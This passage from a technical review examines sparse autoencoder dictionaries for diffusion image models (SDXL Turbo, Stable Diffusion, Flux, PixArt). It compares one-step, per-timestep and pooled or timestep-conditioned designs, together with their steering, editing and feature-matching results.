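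They also tested whether features fire on the concepts their captions describe. For each caption, they generated images from the 100 most similar prompts in the training collection. The feature fired somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts. The other 40% could be due to features failing to fire on their own concept, vague captions, or images that didn't follow the prompt.

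All of these tests used SDXL Turbo at a single step. They show that the dictionaries contain usable features at one noise level, and any claim about other levels depends on that result.

### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark for editing images through a model's internal activations, from an existing set of paired prompts called PIEBench. RIEBench has 296 examples in nine categories, such as adding an object or changing the color or style. One example pairs prompts for a cute bunny and a cute pig, both with big eyes. The task is to turn the bunny into the pig by moving features from one generation run to the other, without changing the bunny's prompt.

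The model generates both images in parallel, and a segmentation model marks the relevant area in each, here the two animals. Each feature then receives a score:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{pig}}_\rho}{\sum_{r} s^{\text{pig}}_{r}} - \frac{s^{\text{bunny}}_\rho}{\sum_{r} s^{\text{bunny}}_{r}} .$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the average strength of feature $\rho$ over the marked area and all steps, and the sums run over all features of the same block. If a feature accounts for 6% of the total strength on the pig and 1% on the bunny, its score is 0.05. The edit adds the features with the highest scores and subtracts those with the lowest, using the formula for masked edits. At each step, every position within a mask receives the same change, whose size varies with the feature's strength at that step.

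A good edit raises the image's CLIP similarity to the new prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original image small. Surkov and colleagues compared edits made with autoencoder features, with the neurons inside the blocks, and with a baseline that moves the entire average activation from one run to the other.

At the same LPIPS distance, the three methods gave similar gains in most categories, but features and the baseline were clearly better than neurons at changing content, color, material and style. Neurons were better at changing objects, but only when the edit could alter the image heavily. No method could change a pose, which is unsurprising because every position in an area receives the same vector. Deletions often failed because the removed object reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

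The dictionary's advantage in this benchmark is that it requires moving far fewer units. The published examples move 40 to 640 features, against 12,800 to 204,800 neurons for the baseline. But the baseline does about as well without a dictionary, and moving more features brings the result closer to the baseline's anyway, apart from the reconstruction error. The scores therefore show that the dictionary retains the information that separates the two images, but not that it divides up this information in the right way.

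In the benchmark, most of the features selected for color, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for the other categories came from up.0.0. Edits rarely used features from down.2.1, even though deleting this block had changed images so much. This may be because both prompts in a pair usually describe similar compositions, or because the masks confine each edit to one area, which suits blocks with local effects.

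### Steering under classifier-free guidance

SDXL Turbo runs without classifier-free guidance, but SDXL normally uses it. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature to both the prompted and the unprompted pass had little effect. A tiger texture was clearly visible when they added it only to the prompted pass, but it disappeared when they added it to both, even at twice the strength. Adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the unprompted one worked best.

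The guidance formula explains why. It can be rearranged as

$$\hat\epsilon = s\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - (s-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) .$$

Suppose that, in either pass, adding the feature changes the predicted noise by $\delta$ and subtracting it changes the prediction by $-\delta$. The guided prediction then changes as follows.

| Where the feature goes | Change in guided prediction | With s = 5 |
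|---|---|---|
| Added in both passes | $s\delta - (s-1)\delta = \delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Added in the prompted pass only | $s\delta$ | $5\delta$ |
| Added in the prompted pass, subtracted in the unprompted one | $s\delta + (s-1)\delta = (2s-1)\delta$ | $9\delta$ |

Guidance amplifies the difference between the two passes, so it does not amplify a feature added equally to both. Doubling the feature's strength gives $2\delta$, still far below the $5\delta$ from adding it to the prompted pass alone, which is consistent with the missing tiger stripes.

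By the same arithmetic, adding and subtracting gives 1.8 times the change of editing the prompted pass alone when $s = 5$. Surkov and colleagues compared the two at equal strength, so the better result may only reflect a stronger edit. Testing this would require strengthening the prompted-only edit by the same factor. Comparisons of steering across papers also need to account for the guidance rule, because the same feature at the same nominal strength can have an effect nine times as large depending on the rule.

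### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues trained a new dictionary for only some of their experiments on other models and step counts, and the experiments vary in how much evidence they provide.

| Model | Steps | Dictionary | Main evidence | Sense of stability it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 4 | Reused from one-step SDXL Turbo | RIEBench | Firing and effect |
| SDXL | 25 | Reused from one-step SDXL Turbo | Example edits | Effect |
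| Flux-schnell | 1 | Newly trained | RIEBench | None, since there is only one step |
| Flux-schnell | 4 | Reused from one-step Flux-schnell | Example edits | Effect |
| Flux-dev | 25 | Reused from one-step Flux-schnell | Example edits | Effect |

The four-step results for SDXL Turbo are the most systematic. RIEBench uses the encoder at every step to measure how strongly each feature fires, then adds or subtracts the same directions at every step. If the features had lost their meaning after the first step, the method would have selected the wrong ones or transferred them at the wrong strengths. But RIEBench averages strengths over the four steps before ranking features, so a feature that is informative at only one or two steps could still rank highly.

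Surkov and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the codes at successive steps. The features stabilized quickly, and successive steps shared many of them. This suggests that the same features remain active in similar proportions, but it isn't evidence about their directions. Small changes between neighbouring steps can still add up, as in the falling overlap that Lei and Yao found on the downsampling side of SDXL.

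The similarity between two codes also doesn't reflect changes that the dictionary cannot represent. Suppose an activation gains a large component halfway through the run, in a direction that the one-step dictionary lacks. The scores of the existing features may barely change, so the codes from before and after could have a cosine similarity close to 1 even though the activations differ greatly.

The test on SDXL is more ambitious because it changes the model as well as the number of steps. Surkov and colleagues added seven features from three of the blocks to two images, a pirate and a cat, in runs of 25 steps (20 according to their conference slides). The features included a cartoon style, a beard, ears, and the patterns of a tiger and a giraffe. For each feature, they started the edit at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and also tried it in windows of only five steps.

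Edits over the whole run changed the images most, and edits that started later preserved more of the original. The five-step windows are more informative, because if a feature works in a window, the network can use its direction during those particular steps. The steering experiments that applied a vector throughout a run couldn't show this. The useful windows differed between blocks, with up.0.1 features beginning to work later than down.2.1 features. This difference fits the coarse-to-fine order of generation and means that a feature's effect isn't constant over the run, even when its direction remains usable.

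This part of the evidence consists of pictures. The researchers picked the features and set their strengths separately for the two images. The pictures show that some features can transfer, but not what share of the 5,120 in each dictionary would.

### The Flux models

Flux is a family of large diffusion transformers whose architecture differs too much from SDXL's to reuse a dictionary trained on SDXL. Surkov and colleagues trained a new one on Flux-schnell, the fast version, again running the model for a single step. They used layer 18's updates to the image tokens, since earlier tests had shown that this layer has a large effect on the output, and kept a random tenth of the updates from one million prompts. The dictionary has 12,288 features, four times the length of the update, with $k$ = 20.

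They then reused this dictionary for four-step Flux-schnell and for Flux-dev, a related model run for 25 steps. The examples show recognizable edits in both. For Flux, RIEBench covers only the one-step case, so the multi-step claim again depends on selected images.

Editing also worked differently in Flux, where adding a feature at layer 18 alone required very large strengths. Surkov and colleagues therefore added the same direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. In the benchmark, this covered 39 layers and outperformed single-layer edits in seven of the nine categories. They guess that spreading out the change interacts better with the network's normalization layers. It also makes it harder to judge from the Flux examples whether a feature is stable across noise levels. If the direction has little effect at some layers for a given noise level, it can still act through the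 others, so a successful edit doesn't show that layer 18 itself uses the feature consistently from step to step.

### Why one step might be enough

SDXL Turbo must produce layout, objects, texture and color in a single step, whereas SDXL only has to predict an average over possible images at its first step and can add detail later. SDXL Turbo's activations at that single step should therefore include many of the features that SDXL uses at different points of a longer run.

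The block roles support this explanation. Surkov and colleagues observe that SDXL Turbo moves from composition to material and style across the layers of a single pass, much as many-step models do across timesteps.

If this is the reason, the "one step" in the title means the only step of a distilled model. A dictionary trained on the first step of ordinary SDXL would have far less detail to learn from, and we have no reason to expect it to transfer as well.

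The other possible reason is that SDXL Turbo started from SDXL's weights, and models fine-tuned from the same parent often keep compatible internal representations. Surkov and colleagues therefore suggest that their dictionaries should also work for most of the roughly 8,700 adaptations of SDXL on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This is a conjecture, since they tested only SDXL itself.

Training a dictionary at one intermediate step of SDXL would help distinguish the two explanations. If common ancestry explains the transfer, this dictionary should work on SDXL's other steps about as well as the SDXL Turbo dictionary does. If the compressed generation process explains it, the SDXL Turbo dictionary should do better, especially for features that belong to other stages of the run. The published experiments don't include this comparison.

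Even when steering works, the dictionary has no information about how a feature changes during generation, because its training data contain only one activation for each image position. It cannot learn that a feature usually appears early and fades, or that one feature tends to follow another. It was also trained only on pure-noise inputs, with no half-finished images, so it had little opportunity to learn any features SDXL may have for telling remaining noise from real texture in such images.

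Steering would not reveal these gaps, because the edits leave the original activation in place. The tiger feature could work perfectly at step 15 even if the dictionary reconstructed only a third of the activation there. That is enough for adding stripes to a cat, but not for understanding what the network computes at that step. Finding such gaps requires measuring reconstruction at each step, as later researchers did when they tested a reused single-step dictionary against other designs. Lei and Yao also compared their shared dictionary with the ones from SDXL Turbo. Surkov and colleagues write that models with more steps would benefit from methods that capture connections across denoising steps. They point to crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several layers at once.

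## A separate dictionary for each timestep

Training a separate dictionary at each noise level of interest avoids the gaps left by a dictionary trained on only one step. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an ordinary many-step model, to follow how its features develop during generation.

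They ran the model for 50 steps with a guidance scale of 7.5 on 200,000 prompts from LAION-COCO, and recorded the updates from three cross-attention blocks at the first, middle and last steps. The blocks were the one at the U-Net's bottleneck and the nearest one on either side of it. They kept updates from the prompted and unprompted passes separate. For each of the 18 combinations of block, step and pass, they trained two TopK autoencoders with 5,120 features each, one with $k$ = 10 and one with $k$ = 20, for 36 in all.

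The table gives the explained variance for $k$ = 20, in percent.

| Block | Prompted: first step | Middle | Last | Unprompted: first step | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 60.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 66.9 | 44.5 | 44.6 |
| Bottleneck | 63.3 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 72.6 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| Upsampling | 65.3 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 77.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |

The first step's activations are the easiest to reconstruct in every block, probably because they contain less information. Scores are highest in the unprompted pass at this step, when the network has only random noise to work on. By the middle step, both passes receive content from the half-finished image, and the difference between them almost disappears. The middle and last steps have nearly identical scores, but their features may still differ because each step has a dictionary fitted to it alone.

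### Naming features by where they fire

Surkov and colleagues asked GPT-4o what a feature's top images had in common. Tinaz and colleagues instead generated images for another 40,000 prompts and used three vision models to tag, detect and outline the objects in them. They avoided language models because they consider them unreliable about counting and spatial arrangement and too expensive to run on many images. A feature gets an object's name if the area where it fires and the area inside the object's outline have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. For example, two squares of equal size that overlap by half have an IoU of one third.

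A feature can collect several names, such as lawn, golf course, grass and football field. To summarize the list, Tinaz and colleagues averaged the names' Word2Vec vectors. (Word2Vec is an older language model that represents each word as a vector, with related words close together.)

The outlines always come from the finished image, even for features from the first step. A first-step feature named "dog" therefore fires where a dog will later appear. This makes names comparable between dictionaries, but they describe the finished image and not necessarily what the activation represents at that step.

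The names became more specific during generation. The average similarity between a name and the mean of its feature's list rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last, while the similarity between different features' lists fell from 0.433 to 0.344.

Other features don't correspond to objects. Some fire almost evenly across the picture and may represent style or setting. Others fire only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture contains. Tinaz and colleagues suspect these position-specific features are artifacts of training, because an autoencoder designed for $k$ active features may use them to reduce its error when it has too few meaningful ones.

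### Predicting the layout from the first step

If first-step features fire where objects will later appear, they should predict the layout of the finished image. Tinaz and colleagues tested this on 5,000 new prompts. At each image position, they converted the names of the strongest features into a word vector and compared it with each noun in the prompt. The positions with a high enough similarity to a noun formed the predicted outline of that object.

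At the first step, the bottleneck features predicted the outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognizable yet. Accuracy was higher at the middle step and barely improved after that, which suggests that the layout is mostly settled halfway through. Accuracy also leveled off partly because the reference outlines were often less accurate than the late predictions. The upsampling block gave the best outlines and the bottleneck the worst, since the bottleneck divides the image into only 8 by 8 positions.

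It is hard to tell how good 0.26 is, because Tinaz and colleagues don't compare it with a simple baseline. A method that always put the sky at the top and people in the middle would also get some overlap. This is a real concern because first-step features from the unprompted pass also predicted a rough layout, though less accurately. At that point the pass has received no information about the prompt, so its activations can't indicate whether the picture will contain a dog or a church.

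The starting noise may already make objects more likely to appear in certain places, which would be a real finding about the model. But part of the score could also come from common positions, such as grass at the bottom of an image. Comparing each predicted outline with a second image generated from the same prompt but different noise would separate the two explanations.

### Editing early, in the middle and late

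Tinaz and colleagues then edited the bottleneck block during three stages of the run. They used the first step's dictionary for the first 40% of the run, the middle step's for the next 40% and the last step's for the last 20%. They had trained each dictionary on a single step, so their edits relied on its features remaining usable for 10 or 20 steps.

To move an object, they took all the features labeled with its name, added their directions in one quarter of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters. A segmentation model then located the object, and the edit counted as a success if the object's center was in the intended quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

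Each style edit added a single feature's direction at every position. Three features, for a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings, were tested on 1,000 prompts. An edit counted as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the names in the feature's list. LPIPS measured how much the image changed overall.

| Stage | Object in intended quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
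|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the early and late figures for style edits. The ones here follow its table.)

Early edits could move objects, but attempts to change the style rearranged the scene without giving it the intended look. Middle-stage edits could turn a picture into a cartoon while keeping its objects in place, but attempts to move objects mostly caused distortions. One such attempt turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book already in the scene. Late edits of either kind changed only fine texture.

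Late style edits worked less well than their 78% success rate suggests. Any rise in similarity counts as a success, so even an edit unrelated to the style could succeed about half the time. The average rise was less than a third of the average rise in the middle stage.

The stages differed in edit strength and number of steps as well as timing. For moving objects, the nominal strength was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, and the late stage had half as many steps as the others. The distortions in the middle stage suggest that stronger edits wouldn't have helped much there, but the table alone isn't enough to establish that.

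The style edits used a feature from a different dictionary at each stage. They could have failed in the early stage because the network can't yet use a style direction, or because the first-step feature was a poor match for the middle-step one. Applying the middle step's cartoon direction during the early stage would help distinguish these explanations. Surkov and colleagues kept each direction fixed in their SDXL edits, and their results suggest that timing matters by itself.

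Tinaz and colleagues give two possible reasons why early edits needed so much strength. One is that the U-Net's skip connections carry activations from the downsampling side to the upsampling side, bypassing the bottleneck. The other is that the unprompted pass was left unedited. The second reason is less convincing, because classifier-free guidance amplifies an edit that affects only the prompted pass.

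In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Tinaz and colleagues concluded that early features concern low-level image properties. They had made early edits using features with names such as comic book cover, computer screen and books, and each feature produced similar lines, edge directions and gradients across images. The later version emphasizes composition instead. Both versions report that early edits don't control artistic style, but it is less certain what the early features represent.

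### Revelio: the same design on photographs

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) also trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and timestep they studied, mostly in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They passed photographs through the model at chosen noise levels with an empty prompt, rather than recording it while it generated images. They then pooled each layer's activations into one vector per photograph, so their features can show what a photograph contains but not where. Each dictionary had 81,920 features, with $k$ = 32.

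Kim and colleagues measured how specific a feature is by taking the ten photographs that activated it most and computing the standard deviation of their class labels. They averaged this over the 1,000 most active features, so a lower value means more specific features. They also trained small classifiers on the layer's activations, without the autoencoder. The table shows both measurements for Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog breeds, and Caltech-101, which has broad categories such as elephants and sailing ships.

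| Timestep (out of 1,000) | Label spread, pets | Label spread, Caltech-101 | Classifier accuracy, pets | Classifier accuracy, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.99 | 11.91 | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| 25 | 8.59 | 9.35 | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 8.87 | 8.72 | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| 200 | 8.94 | 8.17 | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| 500 | 9.53 | 16.65 | | |

(The label spread for Caltech-101 comes from the bottleneck, and the other columns from an upsampling layer.)

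Fine distinctions were clearest at timestep 25, where accuracy on a collection of aircraft models also peaked, at 65.1%. Broad categories were clearest at timestep 200, perhaps because a little noise hides irrelevant detail. At timestep 500, the features responded more to texture and dim lighting.

The label spread is a crude measure because class numbers aren't quantities. A feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. Labels drawn evenly at random from the 37 pet breeds have a standard deviation of 10.7, so an average of 8.6 means the features aren't very pure. The classifiers provide better evidence for the same pattern, but the effect is small. Accuracy varied by less than three points between timesteps 0 and 200, while at timestep 25, moving from the bottleneck to the better upsampling layer raised accuracy for pets from 70.0% to 88.6%.

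Other models were more sensitive to the timestep. Between timesteps 25 and 200, accuracy on pets fell by 1.7 points in the upsampling layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, by 5.6 in the best block of a diffusion transformer, and by 8.0 in DeepFloyd-IF, which denoises pixels instead of a compressed image.

Kim and colleagues also fed activations from the two timesteps into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Activations from timestep 25 scored higher on detailed description (56.2 against 45.7), while those from timestep 200 scored higher on complex reasoning (70.5 against 67.9).

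These results indicate what information is available at each noise level, but not whether the network represents it the same way across levels. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier for every timestep, and each could rely on different directions. Training a classifier at timestep 25 and testing it at timestep 200 would address this more directly.

### Matching features between dictionaries

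When each timestep has its own dictionary, following a feature over time requires finding its counterparts afterwards. Tinaz and colleagues selected their style features at the middle step, partly by looking at the images that activated them most. For each style feature, they then picked the feature in each of the other two dictionaries whose average word vector was closest to its own.

Matching by name ignores the features' directions and how strongly they fire on the same image. Several features in one dictionary often fire on the same region, so the feature with the closest name may be only one of many plausible matches. Since the names come from the finished image, two features that fire in the same area can get the same name, even if one represents an object's shape and the other its texture.

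Another way to match features is to compare their directions using cosine similarity. A third way is to compare where they fire, since the dictionaries cover the same images and positions. For example, if feature 40 at the middle step is strong wherever feature 12 was strong at the first step, the two are probably related. If they also point in different directions, the network's representation may have rotated between the two steps.

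The cartoon feature has the same number, 1722, in all three dictionaries that Tinaz and colleagues used for editing. If feature numbers were unrelated between dictionaries, the chance that all three would match would be about 1 in 26 million. A likely explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random weights, so feature 1722 began with the same direction in each. Tinaz and colleagues don't say how they chose the starting weights. If the weights were the same, some of the resemblance between the three cartoon features could come from those weights rather than from the diffusion model.

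### Different random starts, different features

A failed match is also ambiguous, because training twice on identical data doesn't produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

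By this definition, two dictionaries with about 33,000 features each shared only 42% of them in the small model Pythia 160M. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary.

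They also warn that starting dictionaries from the same random seed can make them look more alike than they otherwise would. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but the autoencoders it used had all started from the same seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less pessimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again with a threshold of 0.7 but using only the decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable tenth contributed little to reconstruction.

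Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs spanned nearly the same subspace, although each run divided it into features differently. A feature without a close match in another run's dictionary may therefore represent information that the other dictionary spreads over several features.

It is unknown how much this affects Stable Diffusion. Tinaz and colleagues used small dictionaries with a low $k$, and Paulo and Belrose found that both choices made features more reproducible. But Tinaz and colleagues trained their dictionaries only briefly. At the bottleneck, 200,000 images with 64 positions each supply 12.8 million activations, compared with the 8 billion tokens that Paulo and Belrose used. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features was highest in short training runs and levelled off at about 8% in longer ones.

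### A control for the random start

Researchers could test whether features really change between two timesteps by training several dictionaries at each timestep, using the same images but different random initializations. They would then compare how often features match between dictionaries from the same timestep with how often they match between dictionaries from different timesteps.

Suppose that 60% of features match between two autoencoders trained on the same timestep from different random starts. If 58% match between autoencoders trained on different timesteps, the random start accounts for almost all of the mismatch. If only 20% match, the activations themselves must have changed in a way that affects what the autoencoders learn. The same-timestep rate has to be measured at both timesteps, since one may be harder to learn than the other.

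The method of Gerasimov and colleagues would make the test more precise. If a feature reappears in nearly every run at the first step but in no run at the last, that is strong evidence of a change. The concept may still be represented by a different direction or a combination of several features, so the researchers would also have to compare subspaces and firing patterns. Neither Tinaz and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report such a control. Their dictionaries can still show what is present at each timestep, but failing to find a feature's counterpart at another timestep isn't enough to conclude that the model has dropped the feature.

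Naming the features wouldn't replace this control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared from run to run, but automatic explanations of the features could still get high scores.

### What the design costs

Tinaz and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics card to train an autoencoder for each block on either side of the bottleneck, and 20 minutes for the bottleneck itself. But covering all 50 steps for their three blocks and two passes would take 300 autoencoders, or about ten days on the same card for a single value of $k$. Together these autoencoders would have about 3.9 billion weights, more than four times as many as Stable Diffusion. Training each one from five random starts would bring the total to 1,500 autoencoders.

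Using a separate dictionary for each block multiplies the number of parameters again. Lei and Yao calculate that four dictionaries of 10,240 features, one for each of four blocks in SDXL, have 104.9 million parameters, compared with 28.1 million for their shared model. Giving each timestep its own dictionary would add more. Yeung and colleagues later compared per-timestep dictionaries with other designs on the same model, which makes it possible to judge whether the extra dictionaries are worthwhile.

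Each additional dictionary also adds a match, so following a feature through 50 dictionaries takes 49 matches between neighbours. If each match succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of features could be followed from the first timestep to the last. Matching the first dictionary directly with the last avoids the intermediate matches, but activations are likely to differ most between those two timesteps.

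## One dictionary for all timesteps, with or without the timestep as an input

Using a single dictionary for all timesteps removes the need to match features between them. The simplest way to train one is to pool activations from every timestep. Each feature then has the same direction at every noise level, so codes from any two timesteps are directly comparable. However, the pooled activations may be too varied for one dictionary to represent well, so several later designs also give the autoencoder the timestep as an input.

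### Pooling all fifty steps

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained pooled dictionaries to find the features behind an unwanted object or style and suppress them during generation. They used a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 that comes with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. They deleted cross-attention blocks one at a time and chose two on the upsampling side. Deleting one damaged objects the most, and deleting the other removed almost all of the style.

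For training, they took 80 prompts per object from a set that the benchmark's creators had used with another removal method, and ran each prompt by itself and with each of the 50 styles, for 81,600 prompts in all. They ran the model for 50 steps and recorded the activations of both blocks in the prompted pass at every step. With 256 image positions per block, this gave about a billion activations for each dictionary. The autoencoder received them as separate vectors of 1,280 numbers, with no indication of their position or step.

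Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 20,480 features and used BatchTopK with an average of 32 active features per activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.181 for the object block and 0.198 for the style block, so the pooled dictionaries explained about 80% of the variance.

This result isn't comparable with the 45% to 58% that Tinaz and colleagues reached with separate dictionaries at the middle and last steps. It is much better, but Cywiński and Deja used four times as many features, a higher $k$, other blocks and a far narrower range of prompts. Pooling timesteps also makes the score easier to raise. Suppose differences between the timesteps' average activations make up 40% of the total variance. A dictionary that reproduces those averages exactly and captures half of the remaining variance has an FVU of 0.3, although it misses half of the variation within each timestep.

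The dictionaries also worked in runs of 100 steps, which visit about twice as many noise levels as the autoencoder was trained on. Roughly half of the levels were therefore new, but each new level lies between two used in training, so this is a mild test.

To find the features for a concept, Cywiński and Deja computed each feature's share of the total feature strength on images with the concept and subtracted its share on images without it. They repeated the selection at every timestep and ended up with one feature per timestep for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. RIEBench ranks features in a similar way but averages over the timesteps first.

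Because of this, their method would work even if one feature represented a concept early in the run and another did so later. Pooled training doesn't force a feature to stay active throughout, so the dictionary could use some of its 20,480 entries for early steps and others for late steps. It would then amount to several per-timestep dictionaries in one list. A histogram of the timesteps at which each feature fires would show whether this happens. Cywiński and Deja mapped how feature use varies across the image, with more active features in the center than in most of the surrounding area, but not how it varies across timesteps.

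To test how much the codes reveal about the picture at different steps, they classified objects with a nearest-neighbor method, which gives each image the most common label among the five images with the most similar codes. The codes came from the unprompted pass, so the classifier couldn't get the label from the prompt. With all features, accuracy rose as the image became clearer. The one or two selected features did well at most timesteps, but an equal number of random features also beat chance, so information about the object is spread widely over the dictionary. For styles, accuracy began to rise only around the 30th of 100 steps. They classified each timestep separately, so the results don't show whether the same code has the same meaning early and late.

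### Activations that grow during generation

Pooling is harder in layers where activations change size. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that activations in Flux-schnell's residual stream, the running total that every block adds to, generally grow in length over the run, by up to about a factor of ten. Without rescaling, a pooled dictionary would learn mostly from the late steps, whose errors could be weighted up to a hundred times as heavily as those from early steps.

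Shabalin and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on one-step generations and left noise levels other than pure noise for later work, so they did not face this problem. Their dictionaries are closer to the ones that Surkov and colleagues trained on Flux-schnell than to pooled ones. But they had a related difficulty even at a single noise level. A few dozen directions held most of the variance, and ordinary training left more than 99% of the features dead. The remaining live features, fewer than a thousand, still explained over 60% of the variance.

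Whitening the activations before encoding them reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%. Whitening rotates the activations so that their components no longer correlate, subtracts each component's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Skipping the rotation worked about as well. A pooled dictionary for the same layer would probably need separate means and standard deviations for each timestep, since a single set can't correct for growth over the run.

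Shabalin and colleagues also had a language model describe features from their top images and then judge whether the descriptions fitted other images. The features scored higher than the network's own neurons. When steering, they added features only during the first five of seven steps, because adding them at all seven produced visible artifacts. Steering also required a prompt related to the feature. An anime feature changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". So features learned from pure noise can still steer some later steps, though it isn't clear whether the artifacts arose because the feature directions no longer fitted the last steps or because there was too much steering in total.

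### Scaling and shifting the input

Huang and colleagues built TIDE, an autoencoder that corrects each activation according to its timestep before encoding it. They trained it on PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks, using a separate dictionary for each block but the same one across all timesteps. To collect an activation, they took one of 80,000 captioned images, added the noise for some timestep, ran the transformer once and recorded the block's activation.

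The autoencoder then computes

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t), \qquad z = \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x_{\text{mod}} + b_{\text{enc}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. A small network uses the timestep to compute a scale and a shift for each dimension of the activation. It starts from the weights of PixArt's own timestep-dependent normalization, which is sensible because the transformer applies a scale and a shift of the same form inside each block.

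Huang and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary TopK autoencoder. They trained each on all image positions and, separately, on a random sixteenth of them. The table gives averages over the 28 blocks for 500 new captioned images.

| Autoencoder | Positions used in training | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the timestep | All | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| With the timestep | All | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
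| Without the timestep | 1/16 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With the timestep | 1/16 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Adding the timestep as an input reduced the squared error by 17% when training used all positions and by 19% when it used a sample of them. The effect on cosine similarity was much smaller, and training on fewer positions helped more. Much of the timestep's benefit may therefore come from correcting the length of the reconstruction rather than its direction, but the two measures also weight activations differently, since the squared error depends mostly on the largest ones. Huang and colleagues called the improvements "slight" in an earlier version of the paper and "consistent" in the version published at AAAI, with the same figures in both.

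The gain may also be small because these codes aren't very sparse. The dictionaries have 73,728 features, 16 times the length of the activation, and a "sparsity" of 5%. If this is the share of features active at once, each code uses about 3,700 features to reconstruct an activation of only 4,608 numbers. The pooled dictionaries of Cywiński and Deja use 32. An autoencoder with thousands of active features can reconstruct many different kinds of activation without the timestep as an input. The correction could matter more with 20 or 30 active features, but the ablation covers only the 5% setting.

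The AAAI version also measures how replacing the original activations with reconstructions affects generated images. The table shows FID (lower is better) and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the images follow complex prompts (higher is better).

| Model | FID: original | Without timestep | With timestep | Complex prompts: original | Without timestep | With timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
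| PixArt, default setting | 7.30 | 7.93 | 7.45 | 0.412 | 0.352 | 0.392 |
| PixArt, block 27 | 7.30 | 7.34 | 7.64 | 0.412 | 0.382 | 0.352 |
| SDXL | 8.24 | 8.44 | 8.38 | 0.417 | 0.348 | 0.373 |
| Flux-dev | 10.09 | 10.18 | 10.13 | 0.401 | 0.314 | 0.356 |

In three of the four comparisons, the autoencoder with the timestep does less damage. The exception is block 27 of PixArt, where it does more damage by both measures but scores slightly better on prompts about color, shape and texture. The first row may not be a fair comparison, because Huang and colleagues trained their default version on a sample of positions and don't specify whether the ordinary autoencoder had the same advantage. Most of the FID differences are too small to trust without repeated runs.

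All of these figures are averages over timesteps, so they would hide a large benefit from the timestep input if it helped mainly at the noisiest steps. Huang and colleagues say that an analysis of individual timesteps confirms the coarse-to-fine order of generation, but the AAAI paper gives no measurements of how the codes change from step to step.

### A timestep bias for each feature

SharedSAE, which Lei and Yao built for SDXL, uses the timestep at a later stage. It leaves the input alone and adjusts the score of each feature. It also has to handle differences between blocks, because one dictionary of 10,240 features serves the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. An activation here is a block update, and the autoencoder processes it as follows:

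1. It divides the update by the typical size of updates in that block. The divisor is the same for all timesteps, so it doesn't correct for growth or shrinkage during the run.
2. A small adapter for the block makes a limited linear correction.
3. The shared encoder gives every feature a score.
4. The autoencoder adds a bias to each score. One part of the bias depends only on the timestep, and a smaller part depends on the block as well.
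5. TopK keeps the 20 highest scores, and the shared decoder turns them back into an update.

The difference from TIDE is smaller than it looks. Multiplying out TIDE's encoder gives

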